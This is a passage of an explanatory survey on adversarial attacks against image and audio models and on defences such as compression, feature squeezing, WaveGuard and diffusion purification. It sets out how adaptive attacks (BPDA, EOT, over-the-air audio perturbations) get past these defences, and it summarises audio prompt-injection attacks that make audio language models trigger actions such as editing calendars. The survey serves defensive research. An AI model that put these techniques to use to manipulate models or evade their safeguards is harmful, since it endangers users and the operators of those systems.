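# Unified defences against adversarial attacks on image and audio models

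## How one attack method reaches both images and sound

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The changed input is called an adversarial example. A person notices little or no difference between the original photograph or recording and the changed one, but an image classifier names a different object and a speech recogniser transcribes a different sentence. Such attacks are a practical concern wherever a model acts on what a camera or microphone picks up, as in driving systems, face recognition and voice assistants.

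Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, while studying image classifiers. Work on speech came later, and defences for images and audio developed mostly separately. A unified defence would use one design, often a combination of several techniques, against several kinds of attack or several kinds of input (modalities). No established framework does this for images and audio together. The best-known design called unified, the adaptive unified defense framework of Du and colleagues (2024), covers only speech. Other work is spread across methods that compress the input, rebuild it, compare images with sound, retrain the model or prove a guarantee about it. The reason to hope for a shared defence is that attacks on images and audio share a method.

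### Norms, budgets and what the attacker knows

Szegedy and colleagues stated the attack as a search for the smallest change that works. For an image x with m values between 0 and 1, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r that solves

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The symbol ‖r‖₂ is the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line length of the change. The problem cannot be solved exactly for a neural network, so they approximated a solution with a standard optimiser. For every network and sample they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the attacked model's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the model still got 51% of them right. So one can predict little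 about a change's effect from its size without also knowing its direction.

Most later work instead fixes a perturbation budget ε, the largest change that the attacker may make, and searches for the most damaging change within it. The survey by Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, uses this formulation for speech. The choice of norm determines how the change is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice for images, ε caps the change to any single value. With ε = 2/255, the attacker may change every colour value of every pixel by up to two of its 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 budget caps the overall length of the change, and an ℓ0 budget caps the number of values changed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, insist on defining the permitted changes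 before claiming robustness. They use the ℓ∞ set to approximate the changes that leave an image looking the same to a person, and acknowledge that better notions of similarity have yet to be found.

The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, wants and can change. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, uses finer categories because a speech system is a chain of parts. A grey-box attacker knows some of the parts, and a no-box attacker cannot query the system at all, such as a caller who suspects that someone is transcribing her phone calls by machine.

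An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce one particular output. Both are dangerous for image models, but untargeted attacks on speech recognition often achieve little. As Carlini and Wagner (2018) remark in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, a transcript with "sentense" in place of "sentence" doesn't help an attacker.

### From one gradient step to many

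Training a neural network means computing how the loss J, a number for how wrong the output is, would change with each of the network's parameters θ. The same calculation gives the change of J with each value of the input. That list of derivatives is the gradient with respect to the input, and it tells an attacker which way to push every pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on it. For an input x with true label y,

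$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y))$$

The attack moves every value up or down by the full budget, depending on the sign of its derivative, and needs only one pass through the network. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this large budget on the ground that the digits are practically black and white.

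One step in a straight line is a crude search, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) records the later finding that FGSM underestimates how vulnerable a model is in the worst case. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x} J(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

Π is the projection, which moves the result back inside the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping any value that differs from the original by more than ε so that it differs by exactly ε. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget and repeat the run from several such points.

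Mądry and colleagues tested PGD by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at points far apart from one another but with nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they concede that an isolated point with much higher loss could exist. The field has largely acted on this conjecture, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for defences.

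Both formulas work on any list of numbers, not just pixels, as long as the model is differentiable. A digital recording is such a list, typically 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second for speech.

### One classifier, an image and a second of sound

A linear classifier shows why the method carries over. It multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds the products, and picks a class by whether the score w·x + b is above or below zero. A perturbation δ changes the score by the sum of all the products wᵢδᵢ. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the best the attacker can do is to set each one to +ε or −ε so that every product pushes the same way. The score then moves by

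$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

and no permitted change moves it further. The gradient of the score is simply w, so this best possible change is the one that FGSM produces. Goodfellow and colleagues used the argument to explain adversarial examples in general: the cap on each value stays put as inputs get larger, while the total effect grows with the number of values. In their test on telling 3s from 7s, a linear model's error rate went from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

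Suppose ε is 2/255 and the weights average 0.01 in size. These are round figures for illustration and don't come from a trained model. The last column gives the typical shift when the signs are random, assuming every weight is exactly 0.01 in size.

| Input | Number of values | Largest shift in the score | Typical shift from random ±ε noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image, 224×224×3 | 150,528 | 11.8 | 0.03 |
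| One second of audio at 16 kHz | 16,000 | 1.25 | 0.01 |
| Ten seconds of audio at 16 kHz | 160,000 | 12.5 | 0.03 |

If the clean score is 5, the attack flips the model's decision on the image and the ten-second clip, but not on the one-second clip. The method and ε are the same in all three rows, but the threat is about nine times greater for the image than for the one-second clip because the image has more values to change. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on any of the three inputs.

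Recording level, as well as length, makes it hard to compare the same ε across images and audio. A perturbation with an ε of 2/255, or two brightness steps, is hard to see in almost any photograph. In a waveform scaled to run from −1 to 1, the same ε is 42 decibels below the peak of a recording that fills the range. It is only 22 decibels below the peak of a recording that reaches a tenth of the range, so the quieter recording may hiss noticeably. A defence paper that reports one ε for both images and audio has therefore not tested equivalent attacks.

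Real audio models may not have weights of the same size as image models, so the 1.25 is not evidence that speech is safer. The example also assumes linearity, but deep networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which contradicts the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues. The sum above explains why many tiny changes can add up, but it does not predict how a particular deep network will fail.

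### Carlini and Wagner's attack on speech recognition

Turning this toy example into a working speech attack took some effort, because a speech recogniser does not output one label from a short list. Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, a recogniser with an implementation published by Mozilla. DeepSpeech cuts the waveform into 50 frames per second, summarises each frame's frequencies, weighted roughly as the ear weights them, and passes the results through a recurrent network, which carries a memory from frame to frame. For every frame, the network outputs a probability for each letter, for the space, and for a blank symbol.

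Many frame-by-frame strings stand for the same phrase. To read one off, the system merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. Over three frames, with "_" as the blank, the phrase "ab" can come from aab, abb, a_b, ab_ or _ab. The probability of the phrase is the sum over all such alignments π of the product of the per-frame probabilities, and connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the training method that DeepSpeech uses, takes its negative logarithm as the loss:

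$$\text{CTC-Loss}(f(x),p) = -\log \sum_{\pi} \prod_i f(x)^i_{\pi_i}$$

The number of alignments explodes with length, but dynamic programming computes the sum efficiently, and one can differentiate it. That gave Carlini and Wagner what they needed. For a target phrase t they solved

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\text{CTC-Loss}(f(x+\delta),t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad dB_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

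Here dB_x(δ) is the peak loudness of the perturbation relative to that of the recording, in decibels, so a more negative value means a quieter change, and c sets the trade-off between success and quietness. They started with a high limit τ and lowered it each time the optimiser found a perturbation that worked, stopping when it found no more. They backpropagated the gradient through the entire processing chain, including the frequency transform, to all the samples of the clip at once.

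"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" tested the attack on 100 clips from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten wrong transcriptions as targets for each clip. Every attempt produced the target transcription exactly. On average, the perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the original clip, which the paper compares to the gap between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Each extra character in the target made the perturbation about 0.1 decibels louder. Making the system transcribe classical music as speech required a louder perturbation, on average 20 decibels below the music. Making it transcribe nothing at all required a quieter one, more than 45 decibels below the original audio.

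A refined loss, which stops optimising letters that already match the target, lowered the mean distortion to −38 decibels. However, these quieter examples reliably fool only a decoder that takes the likeliest symbol in each frame. They often fail to produce the exact target with beam search, which compares many candidate transcripts.

On speech, a single FGSM step could garble a transcript but could not produce a chosen one. The loss fell at first along the FGSM direction, then levelled off well before the attack reached the chosen transcript. The iterated search therefore works on speech as well as images, but the one-step method largely does not. An audio defence tested only against FGSM has been tested against an attack that fails to produce chosen transcripts even when there is no defence.

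### What the ear and the room change

Researchers have continued to adapt image attack methods to sound, changing how they measure the size of the perturbation. In *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) adapted a computer vision algorithm that builds a single perturbation to fool a classifier on most inputs, and applied it to sound classifiers. Their own variant, which was more successful, minimised the perturbation's sound pressure level instead of its ℓp norm, because they considered this a more realistic measure of perceived noise.

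Loudness is only a rough guide to what people hear. A strong tone hides weaker sounds close to it in frequency and time, an effect called psychoacoustic masking, and an attacker can put the perturbation where it will be masked. Qin and colleagues (2019) adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack to do this in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, according to *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, a survey by Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025). A masked perturbation can be large by any norm and still go unnoticed, so a guarantee stated as an ℓ∞ budget may not cover it.

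An attacker who can give the model an audio file controls every sample, but one who uses a loudspeaker needs the perturbation to survive echoes, background noise and someone else's microphone. Carlini and Wagner's examples failed when played over the air. (Printed adversarial images face a similar test in front of a camera, and some pass it.) Later attacks accounted for the room's acoustics during optimisation. A room impulse response records the sound a single sharp click produces in a room, and combining it mathematically with any other sound simulates playing that sound there. *Imperio* (2019) used simulated responses from many different rooms to find perturbations that worked across them against Kaldi, a widely used speech recogniser. These were more robust than perturbations fitted to real measured rooms, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's room. *An Integrated Algorithm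 for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) included masking and simulated rooms in the same optimisation, whereas most earlier methods found an attack first and refined it afterwards.

Newer targets are language models that accept sound. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) made perturbations that cause models such as Qwen2-Audio to respond as if to a wake phrase or to trigger an action such as changing a calendar entry. They also showed that adversarial noise played through the air can affect innocent users. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) departs further from the image method by reshaping the recording with artificial reverberation instead of adding noise. The optimiser keeps the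 reverberation close to that of a real room rather than limiting added noise to an ε, though one can still measure the distance between the two recordings afterwards.

Some attacks on speech systems use no gradients. Abdullah and colleagues point out that image classifiers mostly work on raw pixels, whereas many speech systems first run hand-written signal processing that only approximates human hearing. Attackers exploit this mismatch, for instance with ultrasound commands that a microphone picks up but a person cannot hear. There is no particular reason to expect a defence developed for images to stop these attacks.

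### When an attack on one model works on another

Black-box attackers often rely on transferability, the degree to which an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues showed this early, when digits altered to fool one small network raised the error of a differently sized one to 20.3%, while somewhat stronger random noise did not raise it at all. Transferability then became a standard basis for black-box attacks on image models.

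For speech, the evidence long suggested that attacks don't transfer between models. Abdullah and colleagues found in 2020 that gradient-based attacks almost never transferred between speech recognisers, even between two copies trained on the same data with the same settings and random seed. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, a 2021 survey, argued instead that transfer was feasible.

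Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, largely explained why the answers differed. They optimised perturbations against two recognisers at once, used a third to decide when to stop, and tested the perturbations on twelve others at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 decibels. Eight of the twelve had gone through self-supervised pretraining, in which a model first learns from large amounts of unlabelled speech. All eight lost the correct transcript completely, and six of them transcribed between 50% and 81% of the attacker's chosen words. For the four without such pretraining, the figure was below 8%. Comparisons within one model family, with and without pretraining, also pointed to pretraining as the cause. Olivier and colleagues suggest that pretraining leads different models to rely on overlapping features.

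Their success rate counts partly correct transcripts, so 81% here is a weaker result than Carlini and Wagner's 100%. The six models were also all trained on the same family of recordings as the models attacked directly. On the two models pretrained on other data, the success rate was about 20%. Even so, the old assumption that speech attacks work only on the model they were made for no longer holds for this class of recogniser, and keeping the weights secret protects it less than the 2020 results implied.

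### What "multi-modal" and "adaptive" can mean

The term "multi-modal defence" has more than one meaning. It can mean applying one method to separate models, such as putting the same kind of filter in front of an image classifier and a speech recogniser. Success there shows that the method works on both kinds of input, but doesn't test it against an attacker who alters picture and sound together. The term can also mean defending a single model that combines both inputs, such as a speech recogniser that uses audio of the voice and video of the lips. An attacker can then alter both inputs jointly, but the defence can also check one against the other.

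An attack can also exploit a shared embedding space, in which a model turns images, audio and text into lists of numbers that it can compare directly. Kapoor and colleagues describe attacks in which an imperceptible change to an image or a sound moves its embedding, and the model then produces the wrong text, image or audio. An attacker can therefore use a weakness in one modality to affect another.

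Readers can't reliably tell from a paper's label which of these it means. For example, Wen and colleagues count any task with audio, video or speech as "audio-visual", and most of the attacks in their main table involve only speech.

"Adaptive" means different things for defences and attacks. An adaptive defence changes its settings with the input or over time. For example, *Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes a defence that trains the model further during use, after a suspicious input arrives. An adaptive attack is designed by someone who knows the defence and plans around it. An adaptive defence may never have been tested against an adaptive attack, in which case its adaptiveness is not evidence that it is strong.

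Carlini and Wagner found that trivial changes to the input break their quietest perturbations, so MP3 compression can look like a defence. But when they included the compression in their optimisation, treating it as though it passed gradients through unchanged, they obtained examples that survived it, with about 15 decibels of extra distortion.

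## Compressing, transforming and rebuilding the input

A defender can clean up a model's input instead of changing the model. In *Compression to the Rescue* (2018), Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues proposed compression as a defence for both images and speech. Their defence compresses each image with JPEG, and each recording with MP3 or AMR (adaptive multi-rate, a speech format), before it reaches the model. These formats are fast, and most platforms already support them.

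Das and colleagues expected compression to work as a defence for two reasons. It discards detail that people can't perceive, which is where attackers tend to hide perturbations, and it is usually non-differentiable, so attackers get no useful gradient through it. They built two systems on this idea, SHIELD for images and ADAGIO for speech, each with its own compression formats and tests.

### What compression throws away

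JPEG first separates an image's brightness from its colour and stores the colour at a lower resolution, because the eye is less sensitive to fine detail in colour. It then cuts the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat patch to a fine checkerboard. The last lossy stage, quantisation, divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Most of the loss happens at this stage, and the step sizes are generally larger for fine patterns.

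Suppose a pattern has strength 43 and the step size is 20. JPEG stores 43/20 as 2, so the pattern has strength 40 in the decoded image. If an attacker raises the strength to 47, JPEG still stores 2, which removes the perturbation. But if the attacker raises it to 51, JPEG stores 3 and the decoded strength is 60, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 20. Rounding therefore usually erases a small perturbation but enlarges one that crosses a rounding boundary, and an attacker who knows the step sizes can aim for those boundaries.

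In *Shield* (2018), Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues argue that JPEG compression makes ordinary attacks mostly harmless. Attack algorithms do not try to preserve an image's frequency content, so they tend to add fine patterns, which JPEG rounds most coarsely.

MP3 does something similar for sound. It splits a recording into frequency bands, estimates which components will be masked by louder ones nearby, and rounds those most coarsely. AMR is designed for the human voice. It represents each short stretch of speech as a signal passed through a filter that models the vocal tract, so it tends to change sounds that no voice could make.

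### The 2018 results

SHIELD compresses each 8×8 block at a quality picked at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80 on JPEG's scale of 1 to 100, which makes it harder for an attacker to predict the rounding. Since heavy compression also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, Das and colleagues retrained copies of the classifier on compressed images at different qualities and combined their predictions. They report that the retraining recovered more than 7 percentage points of accuracy against large perturbations.

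SHIELD was tested on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The undefended classifier got 75.6% of the clean images right, but only about 10% after either of two strong attacks, DeepFool and an image attack by Carlini and Wagner. SHIELD raised accuracy on the attacked images to about 72%. After DeepFool, plain JPEG compression recovered 98% of the original accuracy and SHIELD recovered 95%. The paper's headline claim that its approach eliminates up to 98% of attacks is based on the JPEG result, which measures recovered accuracy rather than the share of attacks eliminated. The attacker in these tests had all of the original classifier's weights but did not know that a defence existed.

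In *ADAGIO* (2018), Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues made 500 adversarial speech recordings with Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech and compressed them before transcription. The word error rate below is the number of word edits needed to correct a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% when the model adds words.

| Compression | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, attacked speech | Attack success rate |
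|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 128.7% | 92.45% |
| AMR | 48.8% | 66.6% | 0% |
| MP3 | 40.0% | 78.0% | 0% |

Compression stopped the attacker from choosing the words in the transcript but did not make the transcript reliable. An attack counted as successful only if the transcript matched the attacker's phrase exactly. After MP3 compression, none did, but the transcripts of attacked speech still had almost twice as many errors as those of clean speech. AMR repaired attacked speech better than MP3 but damaged clean speech more.

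Das and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence because, they argued, an adaptive version of the attack is far too slow and often fails to converge. Carlini and Wagner had already cast doubt on this with adversarial examples that survived MP3 compression. The 0% accurately describes compression's effect on one attack in 2018, but it is little evidence of how well compression works against an attacker who expects it.

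### Getting a gradient through the defence

It is true that compression blocks the gradient, but only in a narrow sense. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so its derivative is zero and backpropagation through it returns nothing. The standard reply is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published in 2018. The attacker runs the real transformation g on the way forward and, when computing the gradient, swaps in a smooth function that behaves roughly like g. Since a compressed photograph looks much like the original, the simplest substitute is a function that changes nothing:

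$$\nabla_x\,\ell(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x\,\ell(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker compresses the current input, computes the gradient of the loss ℓ at the compressed version, and uses that gradient to update the uncompressed input. Carlini and Wagner had handled MP3 compression the same way.

Randomness needs a different reply. A 224×224 image has 784 blocks, so SHIELD can compress it in 4⁷⁸⁴ ways, and nobody can guess which one will come up. But the attacker doesn't need to guess. With expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker draws n random versions of the defence, g₁ to gₙ, and follows the average gradient:

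$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x\,\ell(g_i(x))$$

A change that raises the average loss over many draws will usually raise the loss on the next draw too. Averaging over n draws takes n times as much computation.

BPDA and EOT do not refute the other half of Das and colleagues' argument, that removing information from the input forces the attacker to fit the perturbation into what is left. One has to measure how much louder or more visible the perturbation then becomes.

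### Comparing two answers

A defender can also use a transformation as a test. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi run an image classifier on the original image and on "squeezed" versions of it. One squeezer reduces the number of brightness levels per pixel, and another smooths neighbouring pixels. If the class probabilities for any squeezed version differ from the original ones by more than a threshold, the system rejects the image as adversarial. This relies on the assumption that the classifier will still label an ordinary photograph of a dog as a dog after slight blurring, but will change its label for an adversarial image.

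Each squeezer misses some attacks. Reducing MNIST's nearly black-and-white digits to pure black and white caught every example from six attacks. It worked less well against attacks that change a few pixels by a lot, but median smoothing catches those. By combining several squeezers, Xu and colleagues detected 98% of adversarial examples from eleven attacks on MNIST, and 85% on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of legitimate images.

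A false-alarm rate of 5% is high when attacks are rare. If one image in a thousand is adversarial, then among 100,000 images the detector catches 85 of the 100 attacks but also rejects 4,995 ordinary images, so fewer than 2% of the images it rejects are adversarial.

Xu and colleagues suggested that the approach would extend to voice, where lowering the sampling rate could act as a squeezer. They expected the defence to make attacks considerably harder for an adaptive attacker, but gave no guarantee against one.

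Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, built the speech version and tested it more severely than most input defences of its time. WaveGuard transcribes a recording x and a transformed copy g(x), and flags the recording if the two transcripts differ too much:

$$\text{CER}\big(C(x),\,C(g(x))\big) > t$$

C is the speech recogniser, t is the threshold, and CER is the character error rate, the number of character edits that turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Hussain and colleagues tried five transformations:

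- Quantisation rounds every sample to fewer bits.
- Downsampling discards samples and fills the gaps by interpolation.
- Filtering weakens the lowest and highest frequencies.
- Mel inversion reduces the sound to a Mel spectrogram, a chart of loudness over time in frequency bands spaced roughly as the ear spaces them, and then rebuilds a waveform from the chart.
- Linear predictive coding (LPC) keeps only the settings of a filter that imitates the vocal tract, and resynthesises the speech by driving that filter with random noise.

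All five had a detection accuracy between 95% and 100% against three targeted attacks that took no account of the defence. One of these attacks allowed for room echoes, and WaveGuard still detected it. An untargeted attack that adds the same perturbation to every recording was harder to detect (83% to 92% accuracy), because it garbles the original sentence without steering the transcript towards a very different phrase.

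### WaveGuard against an attacker who knows about it

An informed attacker has to make both transcripts agree on the target phrase τ. Hussain and colleagues therefore ran the attack on both at once:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell(x+\delta,\tau)+\ell(g(x+\delta),\tau) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

They lowered the limit by a fifth each time the attack succeeded, to find how quiet the perturbation could get. The simple form of BPDA broke quantisation and filtering but failed against Mel inversion and LPC, so they wrote differentiable versions of both and gave the attacker the random seed that LPC uses. In the table, sample values run to about 32,768. An AUC of 1 means the detector separates attacked from clean recordings perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

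| Transformation | Limit on change per sample | Average peak change | Loudness relative to speech | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 |
| Downsampling | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.94 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.97 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 |
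| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 |

To defeat filtering, the attacker had to make the perturbation only about one decibel louder. Defeating Mel inversion required a perturbation about 30 decibels louder, which was plainly audible. At the lower limit of 500, the attack never produced the exact target phrase from a recording that had passed through Mel inversion or LPC.

Hussain and colleagues attribute this to what the two transformations keep. A Mel spectrogram discards phase (the exact timing of each wave) and merges neighbouring frequencies. Changes to the discarded detail have no effect, so an attacker has to alter the coarse pattern of loudness, much of which people also hear. LPC keeps little more than the shape of the vocal tract, so the attacker has to change something close to the phonetic content. Filtering and quantisation allow far more changes that a person would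 not notice.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't quite establish it. An attack may fail because no quiet perturbation exists or because the optimiser didn't find one. The rebuilding step in Mel inversion estimates the missing phase over many iterations, and gradients through such a procedure may be poor. The 30-decibel figure therefore applies only to the best attack that Hussain and colleagues found in 5,000 iterations per recording. Their attack also minimised the size of the perturbation and didn't use masking, so a louder perturbation might still be harder to hear.

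### Adding noise and taking it away

Compression formats discard data by fixed rules, whereas purification rebuilds the whole input using a generative model that has learned what typical images or sounds are like. Early purifiers did badly once attackers adapted to them. In a comparison by Nie, Guo and colleagues (*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, 2022), PixelDefend, from 2018, kept only 9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack with BPDA and EOT.

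Their own method, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. During training, such a model sees images with different amounts of random noise and learns to take the noise out. DiffPure needs no retraining of the classifier and no adversarial examples. It first mixes noise into the suspicious image xₐ, up to a chosen time t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (nothing but noise):

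$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha(t)=e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$$

Here ϵ is standard Gaussian noise and β sets how fast the noise grows. If α(t*) is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the image is scaled by about 0.95 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A perturbation with a budget of 8/255 changes each value by at most about 0.06, roughly a fifth of that standard deviation.

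DiffPure then runs the model backwards from t* to 0 in small steps, following

$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,\big[x+2\,s_\theta(x,t)\big]\,dt+\sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w}$$

The network s_θ estimates the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, and the last term adds a little random noise at each step. The result is a clean-looking image close to the input, and DiffPure passes it to the ordinary classifier.

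Everything depends on t*. With too little noise the perturbation survives, and with too much the model may rebuild a convincing picture of something else. Nie and colleagues prove a result on each side. As t grows, the distributions of clean and attacked images move steadily closer together. The distance between the purified image and the clean original x, meanwhile, stays with high probability within

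$$\|\hat{x}(0)-x\| \le \|\epsilon_a\|+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_\delta+\gamma(t^*)\,C_s$$

where ϵₐ is the perturbation, γ(t*) is half the integral of β up to t*, and the two C's are constants. The last two terms grow with t*, so the bound is smallest when one adds no noise at all. It limits the damage that purification can do, but does not show that purification removes anything. For that, Nie and colleagues rely on experiments.

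On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm, DiffPure kept 70.6% robust accuracy, against 65.2% for the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture without extra training data. On ImageNet, with ε = 4/255 and a ResNet-50 classifier, it kept 40.9%, against 37.9% for the best competitor. Its advantage was larger when the defence had to cover several types of attack. A model trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 49.0% under those attacks, 19.2% under ℓ2 attacks and 4.8% under an attack that shifts pixels sideways, while DiffPure kept 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%. However, the best t* ranged from 0.075 to 0.15 depending on the attack type, which a defender can't know in advance.

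### How well did the attackers do their job?

A proper attack on DiffPure has to pass gradients back through all the denoising steps, which takes more memory as the number of steps grows. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs only a fixed amount of memory. They also averaged over 20 random runs (expectation over transformation, or EOT). The attack took so much computation that they tested only 512 images.

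Two results from Nie and colleagues show how much the choice of attack matters. With the same classifier, t* and budget, DiffPure had 81.4% robust accuracy against an attack that approximated the gradient with BPDA, but 70.6% against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, when it had the full gradient. Testing only with the BPDA attack would have overstated robust accuracy by about eleven points. When Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from the denoising steps, robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They took this as a sign that randomness makes the defence stronger, but it also means that a good part of the measured robustness depends on how well the attacker averages the randomness out.

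The adjoint method gives an accurate gradient only if the numerical solver's errors are small. *DiffAttack* (2023), which targets diffusion purification, attributes the failure of earlier automated attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness, and reports successful attacks after addressing all three. DiffPure's 2022 figures are therefore better read as an upper limit on its robustness. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists segment-by-segment backpropagation through purifiers among the established methods for attacking image models.

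Newer purifiers guide the denoising towards the original input to preserve more of the image. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) notes that these guided versions lack the basic evaluation and recommended settings that researchers have worked out for DiffPure.

### The same method on a waveform

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, applied the method to speech and called it AudioPure. They took DiffWave, an existing diffusion model for sound, ran the first 3 of its 200 noise steps on the waveform, and then reversed them. The task was to recognise spoken digits.

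A 100-step ℓ∞ PGD attack with ε = 0.002 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 1%, both without a defence and with smoothing, downsampling or filtering. This is consistent with WaveGuard's results for simple transformations. Accuracy under the attack was 71% with adversarial training and 84% with AudioPure, which scored 97% on clean recordings. Under an ℓ2 attack, adversarial training fell to 65% and AudioPure stayed at 84%. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to adversarial training's weakness against attacks it hasn't seen. Part of the reason may be that the ℓ2 attack was less constrained. Its budget of 0.253 is almost exactly the ℓ2 norm of a change of 0.002 to each of 16,000 samples, so it allows every change the ℓ∞ attack allows, as well as others.

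Adversarial training did better in one test, a black-box attack called FAKEBOB, where it kept 92% to AudioPure's 86%.

The trade-off in the amount of noise appears clearly in the robust accuracies that Wu and colleagues measured:

| Budget ε | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 94% | 90% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| 0.004 | 76% | 89% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
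| 0.008 | 27% | 70% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
| 0.016 | 0% | 21% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

A single step works best against the weakest attacker but is useless against the strongest. Five steps remain effective across the whole range of attack strengths, but score ten points lower than a single step when the attack is weak. These figures all somewhat overstate robustness because they come from a PGD attack with only 10 steps, and Wu and colleagues found that the attack needs about 70 to reach full strength.

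Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, also gives AudioPure a guarantee for part of its test set. At the lower of two noise levels, 40% of recordings had a proven correct answer for every change up to an ℓ2 length of 0.25, nearly the budget of the attack tests. This is lower than the measured 84% partly because the guarantee requires much heavier noise, under which only 45% of recordings had a certified correct answer even at radius zero. A classifier trained on noisy recordings, without a diffusion model, reached 39% at a length of 0.25. AudioPure had a clear advantage only for larger changes, certifying 13% of recordings at a length of 1.5, compared with 3% for the other classifier.

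### Purifying images and sounds after an embedding attack

*Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (Dou, Hu and colleagues, 2024) runs one attack, CrossFire, on both images and audio, and tests transformations and purifiers against it. The attack targets ImageBind, an encoder that places images, sounds and text in a shared embedding space. To make a photograph match the text "A huge tiger", CrossFire generates an image of a tiger, then uses PGD to move the photograph's embedding towards that of the generated image. For sounds, it generates a recording instead. The attack succeeds at image generation if a generator given the embedding produces a tiger, and at text generation if a language model given it writes "tiger".

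| Input | Defence | Success, generated image | Success, generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | None | 98% | 87% |
| | Doubling the size | 97% | 87% |
| | Halving the size | 97% | 85% |
| | Random rotation | 97% | 86% |
| | JPEG | 91% | 79% |
| | Diffusion purification | 87% | 75% |
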